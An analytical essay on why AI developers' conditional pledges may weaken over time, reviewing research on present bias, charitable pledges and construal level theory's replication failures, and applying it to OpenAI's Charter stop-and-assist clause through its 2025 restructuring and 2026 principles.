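People may also agree to a distant burden because they expect it to be easier by then. Zauberman and Lynch (2005) found that people expect to have more "slack", or spare time, in the future than they have today, but are more realistic about spare money. The researchers explain in a Scripps Howard news report, *IT'S ABOUT TIME Overcommitted?*, that people forget how things fill up their days. Income and bills usually change less, so people find them easier to predict.

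The speaker with the empty October calendar could have made this mistake even without present bias, because it is a mistake about circumstances. *Time Perception and Retirement Saving* lists perceived slack as one reason people discount the future, and changes in their sense of how far away a date is as another.

A developer could make a similar mistake about its future capacity by assuming that it will have better safeguards, more staff and more room to slow down when a pledge falls due. Karnofsky's hope that Anthropic would later work out how to protect its model weights sounds a little like this, although he had doubts from the start.

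### Charitable promises that people can withdraw

A promise to give to charity also resembles a developer's pledge in that someone else benefits from it and the promiser can get credit just for saying yes. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia (2016), in *Time-Inconsistent Charitable Giving*, asked people in a laboratory to give $5 of their participation fee to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households. Of 179 people asked to give immediately, 31% agreed. Of another 173, who also had to decide on the spot but would pay out of the following week's fee, 45% agreed.

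A second experiment suggests that this pattern, which resembles present bias, has another explanation. In it, 163 people decided twice whether to make the same $5 gift, once a week ahead and once on the day. About 23% said yes in advance and no on the day, while 14% did the opposite. Participants also chose a 10%, 50% or 90% chance that their early answer would be the one that counted. Anyone who wanted to give and feared losing their resolve should have picked 90%. Of the 37 people who switched from yes to no, only seven picked 90%, while 24 picked 10%.

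Andreoni and Serra-Garcia attribute this pattern mainly to people's concern for how they look to others or to themselves. Agreeing to give makes a person look generous immediately, and a gift that takes a week to go through lets them enjoy looking generous twice. In the model, someone can plan from the start to say yes now and no later, so the person's preferences never reverse. Some participants behaved as if they were struggling with temptation, but too few to explain the overall result.

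In a companion paper, *The Pledging Puzzle*, Andreoni and Serra-Garcia (2021) studied promises that people could openly take back. Participants could say they would like to donate $5 the next week, with the added words "Ask me again next week, and I will make my final decision." Such a pledge is fairly close to a policy that a company can rewrite.

When people could only pledge to give later or refuse, 66% pledged. That was about twice the share who agreed to give when they could only give at once or refuse. But 47% of the pledgers who received no further message withdrew a week later. Of everyone offered only the pledge and sent no further message, including those who refused, 35% gave, compared with 31% of those who could only give at once, a difference that could be due to chance.

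Another group could give immediately, pledge or refuse. The most willing donors gave immediately. Of those who pledged instead and received no message, 71% later withdrew, but going by the reported percentages, that figure is based on only 24 people. The two papers also appear to use the same 179 people as their give-immediately group, so they are not fully independent evidence.

Some pledgers received a thank-you email within hours of pledging. In the group that could also have given immediately, 48% of those who got the email withdrew, compared with 71% of those who didn't, though the statistical evidence for this difference is borderline. Pledgers in that group who got the email also reported feeling more pressure to donate, which suggests that it worked partly by making withdrawal more uncomfortable. A rival laboratory that expects help under a stop-and-assist clause could put similar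 pressure on a company, but the many people a pause pledge protects would find it much harder to organise a reminder.

For a company, the gap between the 66% who pledged and the 35% who gave is probably more worrying than the two minutes of postponed typing. Many people in these experiments agreed to give when it cost them nothing, then declined when it cost $5, which doesn't require discounting the future in any unusual way.

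### Save More Tomorrow

People do keep some promises to take on a burden later. *Save More Tomorrow* (2004), by the economists Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi, describes a plan in which workers agree to put part of their future pay rises into a retirement account. The first company to try the plan offered it to workers who had turned down advice to save more immediately. Of these, 78% joined, and 80% of those who joined were still in the plan after their fourth pay rise. Their average saving rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay over 40 months.

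The payroll system increased these workers' contributions automatically with each pay rise, and nobody asked them to confirm their decision. They could leave at any time, but they had to take action to do so. Because each increase came out of a pay rise, their take-home pay didn't fall.

Charities can use a similar method with regular donors. Conner's *Help People Do the Right Thing* describes research by the economist Anna Breman, who found that donors increased their regular gifts by more when the charity asked them to start the increase later instead of at once.

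Later research found that automatic saving has smaller effects in the long run. In *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), Choi, Laibson and colleagues analysed nine American workplace retirement plans. After accounting for the many workers who opt out of automatic increases, change jobs or withdraw their savings when they leave, they estimated that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by 0.6% of income and automatic increases raise it by another 0.3%. Unlike Thaler and Benartzi's workers, the workers in these plans had not actively promised anything, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that inertia works only while people stay in the arrangement that relies on it.

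A saver keeps the promise by doing nothing, but inertia usually works against a developer's pledge, because training and the spending and contracts that support it continue unless someone intervenes. To keep a pause pledge, someone has to decide that the trigger has occurred, persuade colleagues who may disagree and then order an expensive pause. Under the stop-and-assist clause, the company also has to negotiate with the rival it is supposed to help.

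A developer could change this by arranging for training to stop at a capability threshold unless its board voted to continue. If the board were divided or hesitant, the pledge would then be kept by default. This might not work as well as it does for savers, because they get their money back in retirement. Most of the benefit of a pause goes to other people, so the board would have a stronger reason to vote to continue.

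### From one week to eight years

None of these experiments asked people to promise a sacrifice years ahead and then decide again when it fell due. In the snack, work and charity experiments, people made their second decision a week after the first. Thaler and Benartzi's savers kept to their plan for more than three years, but they never had to decide again to stay in it. By comparison, OpenAI published its stop-and-assist clause in 2018, more than seven years ago.

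A one-week experiment also can't show how a preference would change over eight years. One week may be long enough to reveal all of the bias that the beta-delta formula predicts, but under the hyperbolic formula the effect would keep growing with the delay.

The stakes differ even more. Participants risked a piece of fruit, $5 or a few minutes of boredom, and some may not have thought hard about it. A board deciding whether to give up its lead in AI would take longer and hire advisers, which might make it more consistent, but it would also have far more to gain from finding a reason to continue. Small experiments give little indication of which effect would be stronger.

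Each participant also decided alone. When a committee has to approve a pause, members who oppose it can prevent it just by delaying the decision, even if most of their colleagues would prefer to keep the pledge. The experiments on group discounting don't capture this, because their groups had to make a choice.

Finally, participants knew exactly when their second decision would come, whereas nobody knows when AGI will arrive or whether everyone will agree it has. Reddinger (2025) tested how risk affects present bias by asking workers to divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, first two days ahead and then when the work was about to start. Workers showed far more bias when their choice was certain to take effect. Augenblick and colleagues put only one of each person's many decisions into effect, so they may have underestimated the bias people show when they know a decision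 will count.

If the same is true of companies, a developer might keep to a pledge fairly easily while it is still arguing about whether the trigger has occurred. It would be most tempted to abandon the pledge just after someone with authority ruled that the trigger had occurred. But Reddinger's workers waited two days and had less than an hour of work at stake, so this is only a guess about how a company would behave.

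## Construal level theory and its replication record

While hyperbolic discounting concerns how much people value a delayed outcome, construal level theory concerns which of its features they think about. The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman presented the theory in 2003, building on experiments from 1998. Their 2010 review, *Construal-level theory of psychological distance*, argues that thinking about the future, a remote place, another person's perspective or an imaginary event always involves the same mental operation, which is to picture things more abstractly the further they are from one's own here and now.

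If the theory is right, a company could turn against its own pledge just because it thinks about the pledge differently once the trigger is close, even if the company isn't impatient.

### From distance to choice

The theory starts from the fact that people know few details about distant things. Someone planning for a distant time or place therefore does better to think in general terms, which will still apply whatever the details turn out to be. Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues (2015) illustrate this in *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* with a request to play some music, which makes sense almost anywhere, while a request to play a CD makes sense only where people own CDs.

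Thinking about an event in general terms also leads people to consider its central features, especially those connected to its goal, and ignore the rest. Trope and Liberman count desirability (how good the result would be) as central and feasibility (how easy the result is to bring about) as secondary. A person's values belong with desirability because they are general, while incidental drawbacks belong with feasibility. So as an event gets further away, desirability and values should matter more to people's choices, and feasibility and incidental drawbacks should matter less.

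Suppose a company rates the good a pledge would do at 10 and the trouble of keeping it at 8. While the trigger is remote, it weights the good at 0.7 and the trouble at 0.3, so the pledge's net value is 7 − 2.4 = 4.6. When the trigger is close, the weights swap and the net value falls to 3 − 5.6 = −2.6, even though the company's ratings of the good and the trouble haven't changed. These weights are invented, since the theory doesn't supply any, but they show how a preference could reverse.

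Under construal level theory, the company could change its mind even if the cost and benefit arrived on the same day. Discounting can't explain such a reversal, because any discount formula would reduce both equally. In the discounting examples, the company backed out because the cost came four years before the benefit.

Psychologists call the effect of distance on abstraction the "direct effect", and the later effects on judgements and choices "downstream effects". Liberman and Trope tested the direct effect in 1998 with 32 people and a list of 19 everyday activities. For each activity, participants chose between a description of how one does it and a description of why. For locking a door, the options were "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". Some participants imagined doing the activities tomorrow, and others next year.

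The next-year group chose more of the "why" descriptions. Calderon and colleagues recalculated the difference from the published statistics and got 0.92 standard deviations (d = 0.92). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the next-year group would score higher than one from the tomorrow group about 74% of the time. But because there were so few participants, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.18 to 1.66, so the true effect could have been anywhere from slight to very large.

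Two later experiments on downstream effects are closer to a developer's situation. Todorov, Goren and Trope (2007) asked people how willing they would be to sign up for promotional campaigns that were either very likely or very unlikely to go ahead. Some campaigns offered something especially desirable, and others were especially easy to take part in. According to Soderberg and colleagues, when campaigns were less likely to go ahead, people were more willing to sign up for the desirable ones and less willing to sign up for the easy ones.

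Eyal and colleagues (2009), in *When Values Matter*, studied what people intend to do in the near and distant future, including how many hours they would be willing to volunteer. The theory implies that how much people value helping others should affect their offers most when the volunteering is far off, because their other commitments for that week are still vague. Offering hours is similar to making a pledge, and it is easier than doing the volunteering.

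### Three predictions about pledges

If companies respond to distance as individuals are supposed to, the theory makes three predictions about their conditional pledges.

Construal level theory most directly predicts that a developer writing about a remote trigger will explain why it would act but say little about how. For example, the developer might promise to put humanity's safety first without naming the person who would order a pause or the test that would require one. The theory also predicts that these procedures will start to appear in the text as the trigger approaches.

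The theory's prediction for the original statement of purpose is less clear. Soderberg and colleagues point out that the theory is compatible with distance making people think more about purposes, less about details, or both. Some researchers have suggested that people think about purposes at any distance and that only their attention to detail changes. In that case, a pledge should keep its original purposes and gain procedures as the trigger gets closer. If distance also makes purposes more prominent, the purposes should fade as the procedures are added.

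The theory also predicts that early discussion of a pledge will mostly be about whether it is a good idea, and that most objections that it is too expensive, too slow or impossible to coordinate will come later. This pattern would be evidence for the theory only if people could have seen the obstacles from the beginning.

Likelihood is one of the four kinds of distance, so an unlikely trigger should have the same effect as one far in the future. A developer that sees a 1% chance of a trigger next year would be expected to write its pledge much as if the trigger were decades away. If the probability then jumped to 90%, the developer would be expected to start worrying about feasibility at once, even though the date hadn't changed.

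This third prediction follows from construal level theory, in which a low probability changes how much the company cares about the benefit of keeping a pledge relative to the drawbacks. Ordinary expected-value reasoning doesn't lead to it, because it shrinks both by the same factor when the probability is low.

None of these predictions specifies when a company's thinking should change. The experiments usually compared dates such as tomorrow and next year, whereas a pledge might go from eight years away to four. Soderberg and colleagues found that the size of the gap between the near and distant dates affected the results, but the theory has no equivalent of the discount rate k for calculating the timing.

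### A medium-sized effect, or almost none

Soderberg and colleagues combined 267 experiments from 106 papers in two meta-analyses, one for direct effects and one for downstream effects. The direct effect averaged 0.475 standard deviations across 125 studies, slightly more than the 0.43 typical of social psychology. The downstream effects were also medium-sized. Both held up across different researchers and settings, which seemed to rule out that only Trope, Liberman and their former students could find them.

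But an average of published studies can be badly wrong if researchers mostly publish the studies that found an effect. In a small experiment, only a large difference is statistically significant, so when the other results go unpublished, the published ones exaggerate the effect. Soderberg and colleagues asked mailing lists and individual researchers for unpublished results, but could not be sure they had them all.

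Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data in a 2024 preprint, using a newer correction for this bias. Calderon and colleagues summarise the corrected direct effect as close to zero. Maier and colleagues also found far more positive results in the literature than studies of that size should have produced, even if the theory were true.

*Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a post on the blog Replicability-Index, argues that this correction pulls estimates towards zero twice. The method starts from an assumption about how large real effects tend to be, then averages the result with a model in which there is no effect. An estimate near zero is therefore not enough to show that the true effect is near zero.

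In *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit*, an earlier post on the same blog, Schimmack analysed 3,970 statistical tests from 200 articles on construal level. He estimated that only 14% of such tests would have reached significance if researchers had reported everything, and that up to 31% of the significant results could be false positives. These figures are rough because his sample included tests unrelated to the theory. He also predicted that a large planned replication project would find effect sizes below 0.2.

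Reanalysing old studies is a hard way to settle this, because every correction relies on a guess about the missing studies. New experiments with analysis plans fixed in advance avoid the problem. One of the best is reported in *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, by Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood. Ledgerwood had worked on the 2015 meta-analysis, which the three now thought had probably overestimated the effect.

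Researchers asked students to pick out the date one day or one year ahead on a screen and spend a minute imagining their life then. The students then chose between a "how" and a "why" description for each of 25 activities. Among the 485 who followed the instructions, those thinking about next year chose 13.88 "why" descriptions on average, compared with 12.60 for those thinking about tomorrow. The difference was 0.28 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.46. This effect supports the theory but is less than a third the size of the one Liberman and Trope found.

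Sánchez and colleagues also listed earlier experiments from other laboratories that had used the same questionnaire. The largest, an unpublished experiment with 897 participants, had found a small effect in the wrong direction. None of the others had more than 150 participants.

The evidence on likelihood was weaker still. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020) repeated two experiments in which people had pictured unlikely events more abstractly than likely ones. Neither replication found the effect, although they had 115 and 120 participants, compared with 20 and 34 in the originals.

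### Seventy-eight laboratories

The large project that Schimmack had in mind collected its data between July 2023 and October 2024, and the results appeared in April 2026. Calderon and colleagues coordinated 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions, which tested 11,775 people, mostly students. The team registered its plan and wrote its analysis code before collecting any data.

Each participant took part in one of four experiments, one for each kind of distance. The experiment on time closely copied Liberman and Trope's from 1998, and the one on place copied a 2006 experiment that had found an effect of 0.55. The researchers could not find suitable experiments to copy for social distance or likelihood, so they adapted these designs.

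The replication team excluded any experiment that had already failed to replicate or whose original results did not fit the theory. They also tested five measures of abstraction by telling people to think abstractly or concretely. Only the questionnaire with "how" and "why" descriptions worked properly. It showed a difference of 1.42 standard deviations, so it can detect a large change in abstraction.

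| Distance | What participants imagined | Effect on abstraction (d) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Doing things tomorrow or next year | 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.16 |
| Place | Moving to a flat near their own city or near a distant one | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.11 |
| Social | A similar or a dissimilar person doing things | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.19 |
| Likelihood | Helping a friend whose move was 95% or 5% likely | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 |

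The effect of time was in the predicted direction but only about 9% as large as the original. On average, participants thinking about next year chose the "why" description for about 0.3 more of the 19 activities than those thinking about tomorrow. A random person from the next-year group would outscore a random person from the tomorrow group about 52% of the time. Five of the 19 activities showed the predicted effect, and five showed the opposite.

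The effect for social distance was larger and opposite to the predicted direction, but it turned out to have another cause. A woman of 24 might read about Hannah, who was 26 and shared her interests, or about Paul, who was 44 and didn't. Before the study, a reviewer had noticed that "why" descriptions tend to sound nicer than "how" descriptions, and people who rated them agreed. Participants apparently preferred to describe someone like themselves in flattering terms. When the researchers adjusted for how positive each description sounded, the effect shrank to 0.006.

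The same adjustment barely changed the results for place and likelihood. It raised the estimated effect of time to 0.12, so the flattering descriptions may have hidden a little of that effect.

Earlier experiments had almost no chance of measuring effects this small. They typically had about 70 participants, but a study would need 4,927 to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.08. If the true effect is about that size, the large effects reported in small experiments mostly reflect luck or selective publication, and the number of such experiments doesn't make them more convincing.

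### What the critics say

Two commentaries in the same journal responded to the multilab study. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* defends the theory and argues that the project fell short of established research standards. It cites inattentive participants, participants who answered in a non-native language, translations that lost the original meaning, and instructions that were confusing, weak or confounded with positive and negative feelings. It also reports a reanalysis of some of the project's data and a new replication, both showing an effect of time on abstraction.

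The complaint about attention has some basis. About 17% of all participants, and 21.5% in the experiment on time, could not correctly say what they had been asked to imagine. When Calderon and colleagues excluded these people, the effect of time stayed at 0.08, but the interval now just included zero. Excluding them doesn't fully answer the critics, because someone can remember the words "next year" and still click through the questions without imagining anything.

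The laboratories had independent translators check each translation by turning it back into English, and the project found no sign that the effects varied between its 15 languages or between countries. If poor translations had hidden a large effect, it should have shown up in the English-speaking laboratories. This comparison is less informative about people who weren't native speakers of the language they answered in, since they could be in any of the groups.

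It is harder to tell whether the instructions made events feel distant. When asked directly, participants rated next year as 0.98 standard deviations more distant than tomorrow, and a 5% chance as 1.98 standard deviations more distant than a 95% chance. However, these participants had just done a different experiment and were rating a short version of the instructions. Calderon and colleagues designed it this way so that the ratings wouldn't depend on what participants remembered or had just chosen. The commentary objects that this did not test the instructions people had actually followed.

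Anyone asked to compare tomorrow and next year with the present will say that next year is further away, but this doesn't show that they felt the difference while choosing how to describe painting a room. However, if weak instructions were the problem, the laboratories where people rated the distances as more different should have found larger effects on abstraction, and they did not.

The replicators do not appear to have published a reply. Their earlier robustness checks address some of the objections, but not the reanalysis or the new experiment.

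The two results on temporal distance may be closer than talk of a failed replication suggests. Sánchez and colleagues' interval starts at 0.10 and the multilab interval ends at 0.16, so a true effect of roughly an eighth of a standard deviation would fit both. The effect might also depend on how hard people work at imagining the future. Sánchez and colleagues had their students find the date and think about it for a full minute, while the multilab study mostly relied on adding "tomorrow" or "next year" to each question. A developer's staff may spend years thinking about AGI, so the more demanding procedure is arguably the better comparison, though it still produced a fairly small effect.

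The questionnaire could also be part of the problem. It covers only the difference between why and how, whereas the theory also describes abstraction in terms of causes and effects, or broad and narrow categories. Calderon and colleagues mention recent research in which a modified questionnaire may have produced larger and more reliable effects of time.

The other commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also discusses the limits of the design and measurement. It suggests asking how the theory should change as evidence accumulates instead of declaring it a success or failure. That is reasonable advice for psychologists, who can revise the theory and test it again. But anyone using the theory now to explain a company's behaviour has to take it as it stands, and a theory that people can revise after each disappointing result gives them very little basis for an explanation.

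### When the first link is weak

The multilab study tested only the theory's first step, that distance makes people think more abstractly. Its participants did not have to decide whether to act. The theory's later steps matter most for conditional pledges, especially the claim that people care less about feasibility when an event is far away, which the study does not rule out.

It does weaken the theory's reason for thinking that they do. In a simple model, the effect of distance on choice equals its effect on abstraction multiplied by the effect of abstraction on choice. Suppose a change of one standard deviation in abstraction changes people's preference for keeping a pledge by one standard deviation, which would be an extremely large effect. With the multilab figure, moving the trigger from next year to tomorrow would then change that preference by only 0.08 standard deviations. With the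 figure from Sánchez and colleagues and a more modest effect of abstraction on preference, 0.5, the change would be 0.14 standard deviations.

Both numbers are much smaller than the medium-sized downstream effects in the 2015 meta-analysis. Either many of those effects were exaggerated too, or distance changes people's choices mainly through something other than abstraction. Calderon and colleagues raise the same puzzle and encourage researchers to look for explanations that don't rely on construal level theory.

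Some evidence suggests that the downstream effects were exaggerated. An earlier experiment found that people judged wrongdoing and good deeds more strongly when they were distant, as one would expect if distance made people rely more on principles. Another team then found the opposite. *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* reports four larger studies intended to resolve the conflict. They found no systematic effect of distance in time, but the effect of social distance agreed with the original finding.

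*Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory*, a 2025 conference presentation, describes an attempt to repeat 20 randomly selected studies with samples two and a half times as large as the originals. Nineteen failed to replicate. Many of the studies were probably about downstream effects, because direct tests of whether distance changes abstraction are rare. Calderon and colleagues went through 844 papers on construal level that the 2015 meta-analysis had not covered and found only six with an experiment on how distance changes a direct measure of abstraction.

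Some downstream effects could still be real. For instance, Rogers and Bazerman found that people support worthy policies more readily when the policies start later. That effect doesn't depend on abstract thinking, since people might just expect to be less busy by then.

These results weaken the prediction about wording more directly than the other two predictions about pledges, because the questionnaire tested something very similar. It tested whether people describe a distant action by its purpose and a near one by its procedure, and they barely did. If the effect on a company's policy were as small as the effect on descriptions of locking a door, nobody could detect it by comparing a handful of documents.

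The wording of a company's public promises is even harder to interpret because the company wants them to sound appealing, and people generally find purposes more appealing than procedures. The company may therefore lead with its purposes whether the trigger is eight years away or one month away. Detecting an effect of distance would require comparing documents that the company had equally strong reasons to make attractive.

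The prediction that an unlikely trigger acts like a distant one has the least support. Neither the two 2020 replications nor the multilab study found that low probability makes people think more abstractly, and the critics' reanalysis and new experiment support an effect of time but not of likelihood. The experiment on promotional campaigns is still evidence that low probability directly changes choices, but only for offers that people could take up at little cost.

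The prediction about late objections depends least on the questionnaire, because it concerns choices. But people might overlook practical obstacles to a distant plan for many reasons, including having more urgent things to think about. If a developer started raising foreseeable obstacles only as a trigger approached, ordinary inattention would explain it just as well as construal level theory.

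## OpenAI's two AGI clauses, 2018 to 2026

OpenAI has made two commitments that depend on the arrival of AGI. It published the stop-and-assist clause in its Charter in April 2018. A year later it began a partnership with Microsoft, and for years their agreement included a condition that Microsoft would lose some of its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. The companies rewrote that condition more than once and dropped it in April 2026. The stop-and-assist clause has kept its original wording, and there is no sign that OpenAI has applied it.

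### The terms of the stop-and-assist clause

OpenAI said in the Charter that it feared late-stage AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a suitable rival was about to finish first, OpenAI would join it, and the rival could then slow down. OpenAI also wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe and beneficial AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said more bluntly that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it", a remark quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a campaign over OpenAI's restructuring.

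OpenAI gave no estimate in the Charter of how far away AGI was. It wrote that the timeline "remains uncertain" and that the Charter would guide it throughout AGI's development. Since OpenAI kept competing with everyone in 2018, it presumably thought no suitable project was within two years of success. Beyond that, a reader could have taken the clause as a promise about the next five years or the next fifty.

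OpenAI didn't define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious". To apply the clause, it would have to conclude that a competitor's motives and safety work were good enough, even though finding fault with them would let it keep competing. In October 2023, Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, published an article that praised Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and fellow board member, thought this was close to obviously inappropriate for a director, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, his sworn testimony from October 2025. He discussed with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether she should leave the board, and at one point he supported the idea. OpenAI's lawyer also asked him about indirect links between Toner and Anthropic's founders. Toner wasn't applying the clause, but the episode suggests how awkward applying it could be, since a director would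 have to praise a rival in much the same way.

The words "comes close to building AGI before we do" could describe a rival that is nearly finished while OpenAI is far behind, or one that is slightly ahead. OpenAI would sacrifice much more in the second case, because it would be giving up a race it might still win rather than one it had already lost. OpenAI's stated reason for the clause supports the second reading, because competitors have the most reason to cut corners when they are nearly level.

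The suggested trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, works badly in a close race, although it seems more precise. Suppose three rivals each have an independent 40% chance of building AGI within two years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. None of them has a better-than-even chance, so the trigger has not occurred, even though this is the kind of race OpenAI was worried about. OpenAI said only that this trigger "might be" typical, so it could act earlier or decide that a particular case was not typical.

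OpenAI would also need to know what its rivals had built but not released. In the same Charter, it predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its own research. If other developers did the same, OpenAI would have less evidence for judging whether a rival was close as AGI approached.

The "case-by-case agreements" also depend on the rival. OpenAI could stop competing without the rival's agreement, but it can't assist a company that refuses its help. The Charter leaves open whether assistance would mean lending staff, sharing computing power or merging, and whether OpenAI could keep selling its existing products.

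The Charter also doesn't say who judges whether its condition has been met. Until October 2025, the obvious candidate was the board of the OpenAI nonprofit, which controlled the whole company. But the directors depended on management for information, and Tasha McCauley, who served on the board from 2018 to 2023, said in a deposition that they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported this from the trial of a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, another co-founder, accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. At the same trial, former employee Rosie Campbell described working on OpenAI's AGI Readiness Team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. At the end of 2024, she learned that OpenAI would dissolve the team. Other staff may have taken over some of its work, but OpenAI lost a group that would have been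 well placed to notice if the condition was met. The jury nevertheless sided with OpenAI, according to the headline of KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

The clause only partly fits the construal level prediction that a developer writing about a remote trigger will explain why it would act but not how. OpenAI stated its reason clearly and left most of the execution for later, but it gave a probability and a number of years, which is more concrete than the theory predicts. OpenAI also had a good reason to postpone the details, because it didn't know which rival it would be helping, or when.

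### The approach to Anthropic in November 2023

In November 2023, days after firing Altman, OpenAI's board proposed something that resembled stopping and assisting when it approached Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about merging the two companies. Palazzolo, in *OpenAI’s Board Approached Anthropic About Merger*, cited a person with direct knowledge who described the approach as part of an effort to persuade Amodei to replace Altman. Amodei declined both the job and the merger, according to two people briefed on the matter who were cited in NDTV's *OpenAI's Board Approached Rival AI CEO To Replace Sam Altman* (2023). OpenAI declined to comment.

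Sutskever confirmed under oath in 2025 that the talks took place (Drew, *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*). In Marketing AI Institute's summary, he recalled that Anthropic was excited at first but that the talks soon collapsed because of "practical obstacles". He also said that other directors were much more supportive of the merger and that Toner had suggested it. Toner publicly disputed his account. The sources agree that the board raised a merger, but not on whose idea it was or how seriously Anthropic considered it.

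None of these accounts connects the proposed merger to the Charter or suggests that anyone thought Anthropic had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. The directors had just fired their chief executive and were looking for another. It is hard to call this a use of the stop-and-assist clause, but it shows that at least some directors were willing to consider merging with a rival, and that their willingness wasn't enough to make it happen.

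Another exchange from that week is more directly relevant to the clause. Sutskever testified that, at a meeting, OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent with the mission. Asked for his own view, he said he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which she would be right, but that at the time his answer was "definitely" no.

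Sutskever accepted the sacrifice in a hypothetical case and rejected it in the actual one. Psychological distance could explain the difference, but the two answers are compatible, since he may have had a stable view about when OpenAI should give way and believed that those circumstances had not arisen. A person who would never accept the sacrifice could also give the same two answers, so his testimony doesn't show whether he held a conditional belief or was making an excuse.

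Altman returned later that week, and McCauley resigned. Campbell testified that she was concerned that the new directors didn't have the same kind of safety experience as the people they replaced. The problem of turnover arose here within days, as OpenAI lost directors who had been willing to put the mission ahead of the company's survival.

### The Charter in the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI used to cite the clause as evidence that its incentives were sound. *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed it alongside a cap on shareholders' returns and a governing nonprofit that could override any for-profit interest. In October 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring that removed the cap and reduced the nonprofit's control. The main business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept a 26% stake, approval rights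 over safety and security decisions, and the power to appoint the corporation's directors.

The Charter might not have survived the restructuring either, since OpenAI's original proposal, from December 2024, did not mention it. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, required the new company to adopt the Charter as a condition of not objecting to the restructuring. A lawyer in the Delaware office called this "one of the key concessions that we got".

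The concession has limited legal force. *What OpenAI told California's attorney general* describes the previous structure, in which the company's operating agreement gave the mission and the Charter's principles precedence over any obligation to make a profit. Not For Private Gain argues that, under the new structure, the stop-and-assist clause would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it isn't. The attorneys general can still take legal action if OpenAI disregards what they required. That makes it risky for OpenAI to abandon the whole Charter, but this one clause would be much harder to enforce. An attorney general would have to show that a particular rival was value-aligned, safety-conscious and close to AGI, and the Charter defines only AGI. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish any information about how it would carry out the clause.

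A director who wanted to apply the stop-and-assist clause would face other obstacles. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore the interests of shareholders. The Charter puts the clause under the heading "Long-term safety", which suggests that this rule should apply to it. But ceasing to compete would also be the largest commercial decision in OpenAI's history, and lawyers could argue for a long time about whether it was a safety issue or a commercial one. Shareholders with two thirds of the votes can also remove up to a third of the directors in any year.

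The Foundation has its own financial interest, because it will receive additional shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain worries that this could lead it to favour speed when the public would benefit from caution. One year after the agreement, *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), written by critics, found that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sat on the company's board. One of the other two, Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second director who was not on the company's board. The nine directors on both boards would have to decide, in the public's interest, whether to impose a huge loss on investors to whom they also have duties.

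### Had the trigger occurred by March 2026?

According to an argument from March 2026, OpenAI's own forecasts and public rankings of AI models showed that the trigger had already occurred. Under the Charter, the argument went, OpenAI should stop competing if it expected AGI soon and a safety-conscious rival had models at least as good as its own.

OpenAI's leaders had encouraged the belief that AGI was near. At an event in New Delhi earlier that year, Altman said that "AGI feels pretty close at this point" and that superintelligence was a few years away, according to *What does AGI mean for OpenAI now?* in The Indian Express. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, 21 months later.

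However, AGI can be very likely within two years without any one project having a better-than-even chance of building it, as in the example of the three rivals. The 2028 forecast is also about OpenAI's own research, with AI systems working "in tandem" with its staff. An AI system could do much of a laboratory's research and still not meet the Charter's definition of AGI, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work.

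Rankings don't fill the gap, because they compare released models on tasks those models can attempt today, while the clause concerns how soon a project will finish a future system. A company could lead the rankings for a few months because it released its model first, or trail them because it was holding back a stronger one.

The argument also holds only if the leading rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, but it is probably the rival OpenAI would find hardest to help. In *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) says the deep schism between the two companies has led to a race-like dynamic towards ever more powerful models.

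So the argument doesn't establish that the clause had been triggered. But it does show that OpenAI was in an uncomfortable position, since it was telling the public that AGI was close without explaining how this affected its promise about what it would do then. If OpenAI meant to keep the clause, it could have published its estimate of the leading rival's chances, or at least named the people responsible for making one. It doesn't appear to have done either.

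### "Our principles"

On 26 April 2026, OpenAI published *Our principles*, in which Altman (2026) named five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He repeated the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but left out the promise to stop competing.

The nearest equivalent is a sentence about resilience, in which Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" until they have sufficiently solved serious problems of alignment, safety or society, "before proceeding further with our work". This is broader than the 2018 clause in that it includes governments, doesn't require anyone else to be ahead, and implies that OpenAI might have to wait. But Altman is describing what he expects to happen, and he doesn't say what would trigger it. A company could also collaborate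 with its rivals on safety research for years while still competing with them.

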